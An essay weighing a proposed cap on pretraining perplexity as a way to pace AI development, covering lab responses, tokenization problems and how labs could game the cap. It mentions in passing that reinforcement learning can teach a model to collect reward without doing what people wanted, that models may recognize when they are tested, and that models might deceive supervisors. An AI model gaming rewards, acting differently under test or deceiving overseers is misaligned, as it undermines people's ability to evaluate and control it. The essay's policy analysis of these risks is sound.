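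OpenAI's figures also suggest that labs may have little time to choose a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these figures that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted testing the models on only a small amount of text.

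### What a cap on perplexity would miss

Kaplan replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a cap would push them toward more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that does not affect pretraining loss.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, according to Ben Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A cap based on pretraining loss that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3.

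OpenAI's models are another example, over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. If the labs had agreed in 2023 to go no further than GPT-4's score, with a small margin for error, the limit might have stopped GPT-4.5, a larger model. But it would have done little to prevent models that reason at length before answering, the most important advance of those years. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would restrict OpenAI more now than it would have in 2023.

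In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap by comparing downloadable reasoning models that had equally good pretraining scores. Their capabilities improved 52 percent as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true at the leading labs, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23 months under a cap, with a range of 16 to 34 months.

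Ivanov is not sure that his result applies to the leading labs, and he treats it as an upper limit on how much a cap could slow them. The models he studied came from developers who were free to improve pretraining as well. Under a cap, those developers would move their money and best researchers to the methods it still allowed, and would probably make faster progress on them.

Getting around the limit this way could also make development more dangerous. Reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, as Lorica notes in his account of Anthropic's reply, because a model may learn to get the reward without doing what people wanted. A lab could also use the waiting period to find better ways to train models. When the limit loosened, the lab might then pass the old limit by a wide margin in a single run, and its safety staff would have had no experience with models in between.

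### Agreeing on how to measure it

The number also depends on how a lab divides text into tokens. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If the first divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,100, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.64. The 10 percent difference in tokens would put the second model below the range from 0.68 to 0.7, even though it predicts the passage no better than the first.

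Labs could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters in the passage, but they would still need to test their models on the same text. OpenAI can't send its private code to competitors, and models may have memorized text that is already on the internet. A neutral organization could keep a collection of new writing and code for these tests, but it would need access to every lab's unfinished models.

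Each lab could instead measure itself only against its own earlier models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which labs train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. If every lab had to stay at its own current best, differences in tokens would matter much less, and nobody would have to negotiate a number because the status quo would serve as the focal point. But labs that were behind would have to stay behind, so those furthest behind would have the least reason to agree.

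Some companies might also cheat. Companies usually want high scores on tests of AI ability, and evaluators have long experience catching models that have seen the answers. Under a cap, a lab would instead want its model to predict the test text badly while remaining good at everything else. Larsen and colleagues point out that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z.

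Suppose such a model would otherwise have a log-perplexity of 0.65, below a limit of 0.68. One token in a hundred in the test text contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a million. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so these tokens alone contribute 0.138 to the average. The score rises to 0.78, and the model appears to be well within the permitted range. An inspector would notice a missing letter, but a lab could much more easily hide a weakness in an obscure programming language or style of writing.

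Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a larger system. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write an adequate safety case, because it at least involves a definite number.

### Measuring what is easy or what is dangerous

According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself concedes several of these problems: labs are hard to compare, advances can come from outside pretraining, perplexity has an unknown floor, and the measure is far removed from tests that people can act on. The last may be the most serious. No one can tell from a log-perplexity of 0.69 whether a model can break into a power station or deceive its supervisors. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which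 scores.

The measure is also a poor fit for Altman and Brockman's goal of limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris and colleagues, 2022) found that people were already worse at this task than fairly small models. By this measure, AI passed human ability years ago, long before it could do most human jobs. The measure can rank similar models, but it can't show how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, which is what Altman and Brockman believe society must decide.

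Computing power would be even easier to measure. An agreement could cap the number of calculations that developers use to train a model, and inspectors could check this by tracking the specialized chips and what they run. But if better methods let developers get the same result with a third of the computing power each year, then after two years a fixed cap would permit models that had once needed nine times as much. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a much better guide than computing power alone, although he is not sure it is the right measure for pacing.

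Tests of particular abilities measure the danger more directly than perplexity does, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has said it prefers them. He also complains that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Anthropic's experience with thresholds helps explain why, since its staff could no longer tell whether their model was above or below one. Pachocki expects ability tests to become less reliable as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested. Perplexity, which is based on a base model's average score over a large body of text, should be harder for the model to distort, though its developer could still do so.

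Lorica would pay at least as much attention to AI's share of the work of building new models and to whether people are getting better at monitoring AI. Both bear more directly on loss of control than any score for predicting text. But a company could report that AI did 40 percent of its research or 80 percent, depending on whether it counted lines of code, hours saved or important decisions, and an outsider would have trouble proving either figure wrong.

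A combination of limits could cover some of these gaps. Labs might agree on both a perplexity limit and a cap on the computing power used for reinforcement learning, so that they would gain less by moving effort from one stage to the other. Each added limit would close a way around the others, but negotiators would have another number to argue over. The public would also find a breach harder to recognize, because few people outside the industry could explain why a score of 0.67 was unacceptable.

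Pachocki's proposal addresses part of the problem by using a measurable limit to decide when labs stop and a safety milestone to decide when they continue. If the limit is crude, a lab will probably sometimes stop too early, or be free to advance by other means for a while. Pressure would build around the milestone, because a lab that had waited six months would have a strong incentive to describe its newest monitoring tool as the successor that the agreement required, and its competitors would be waiting for the same permission.

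Brakel reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in September to let on-site inspectors test the safety of their systems. An inspector could probably read the loss of each training run from a lab's records in an afternoon, but might need months to decide whether a new way of monitoring models worked. During those months, the lab would be paying for idle computers and repeatedly asking to restart.
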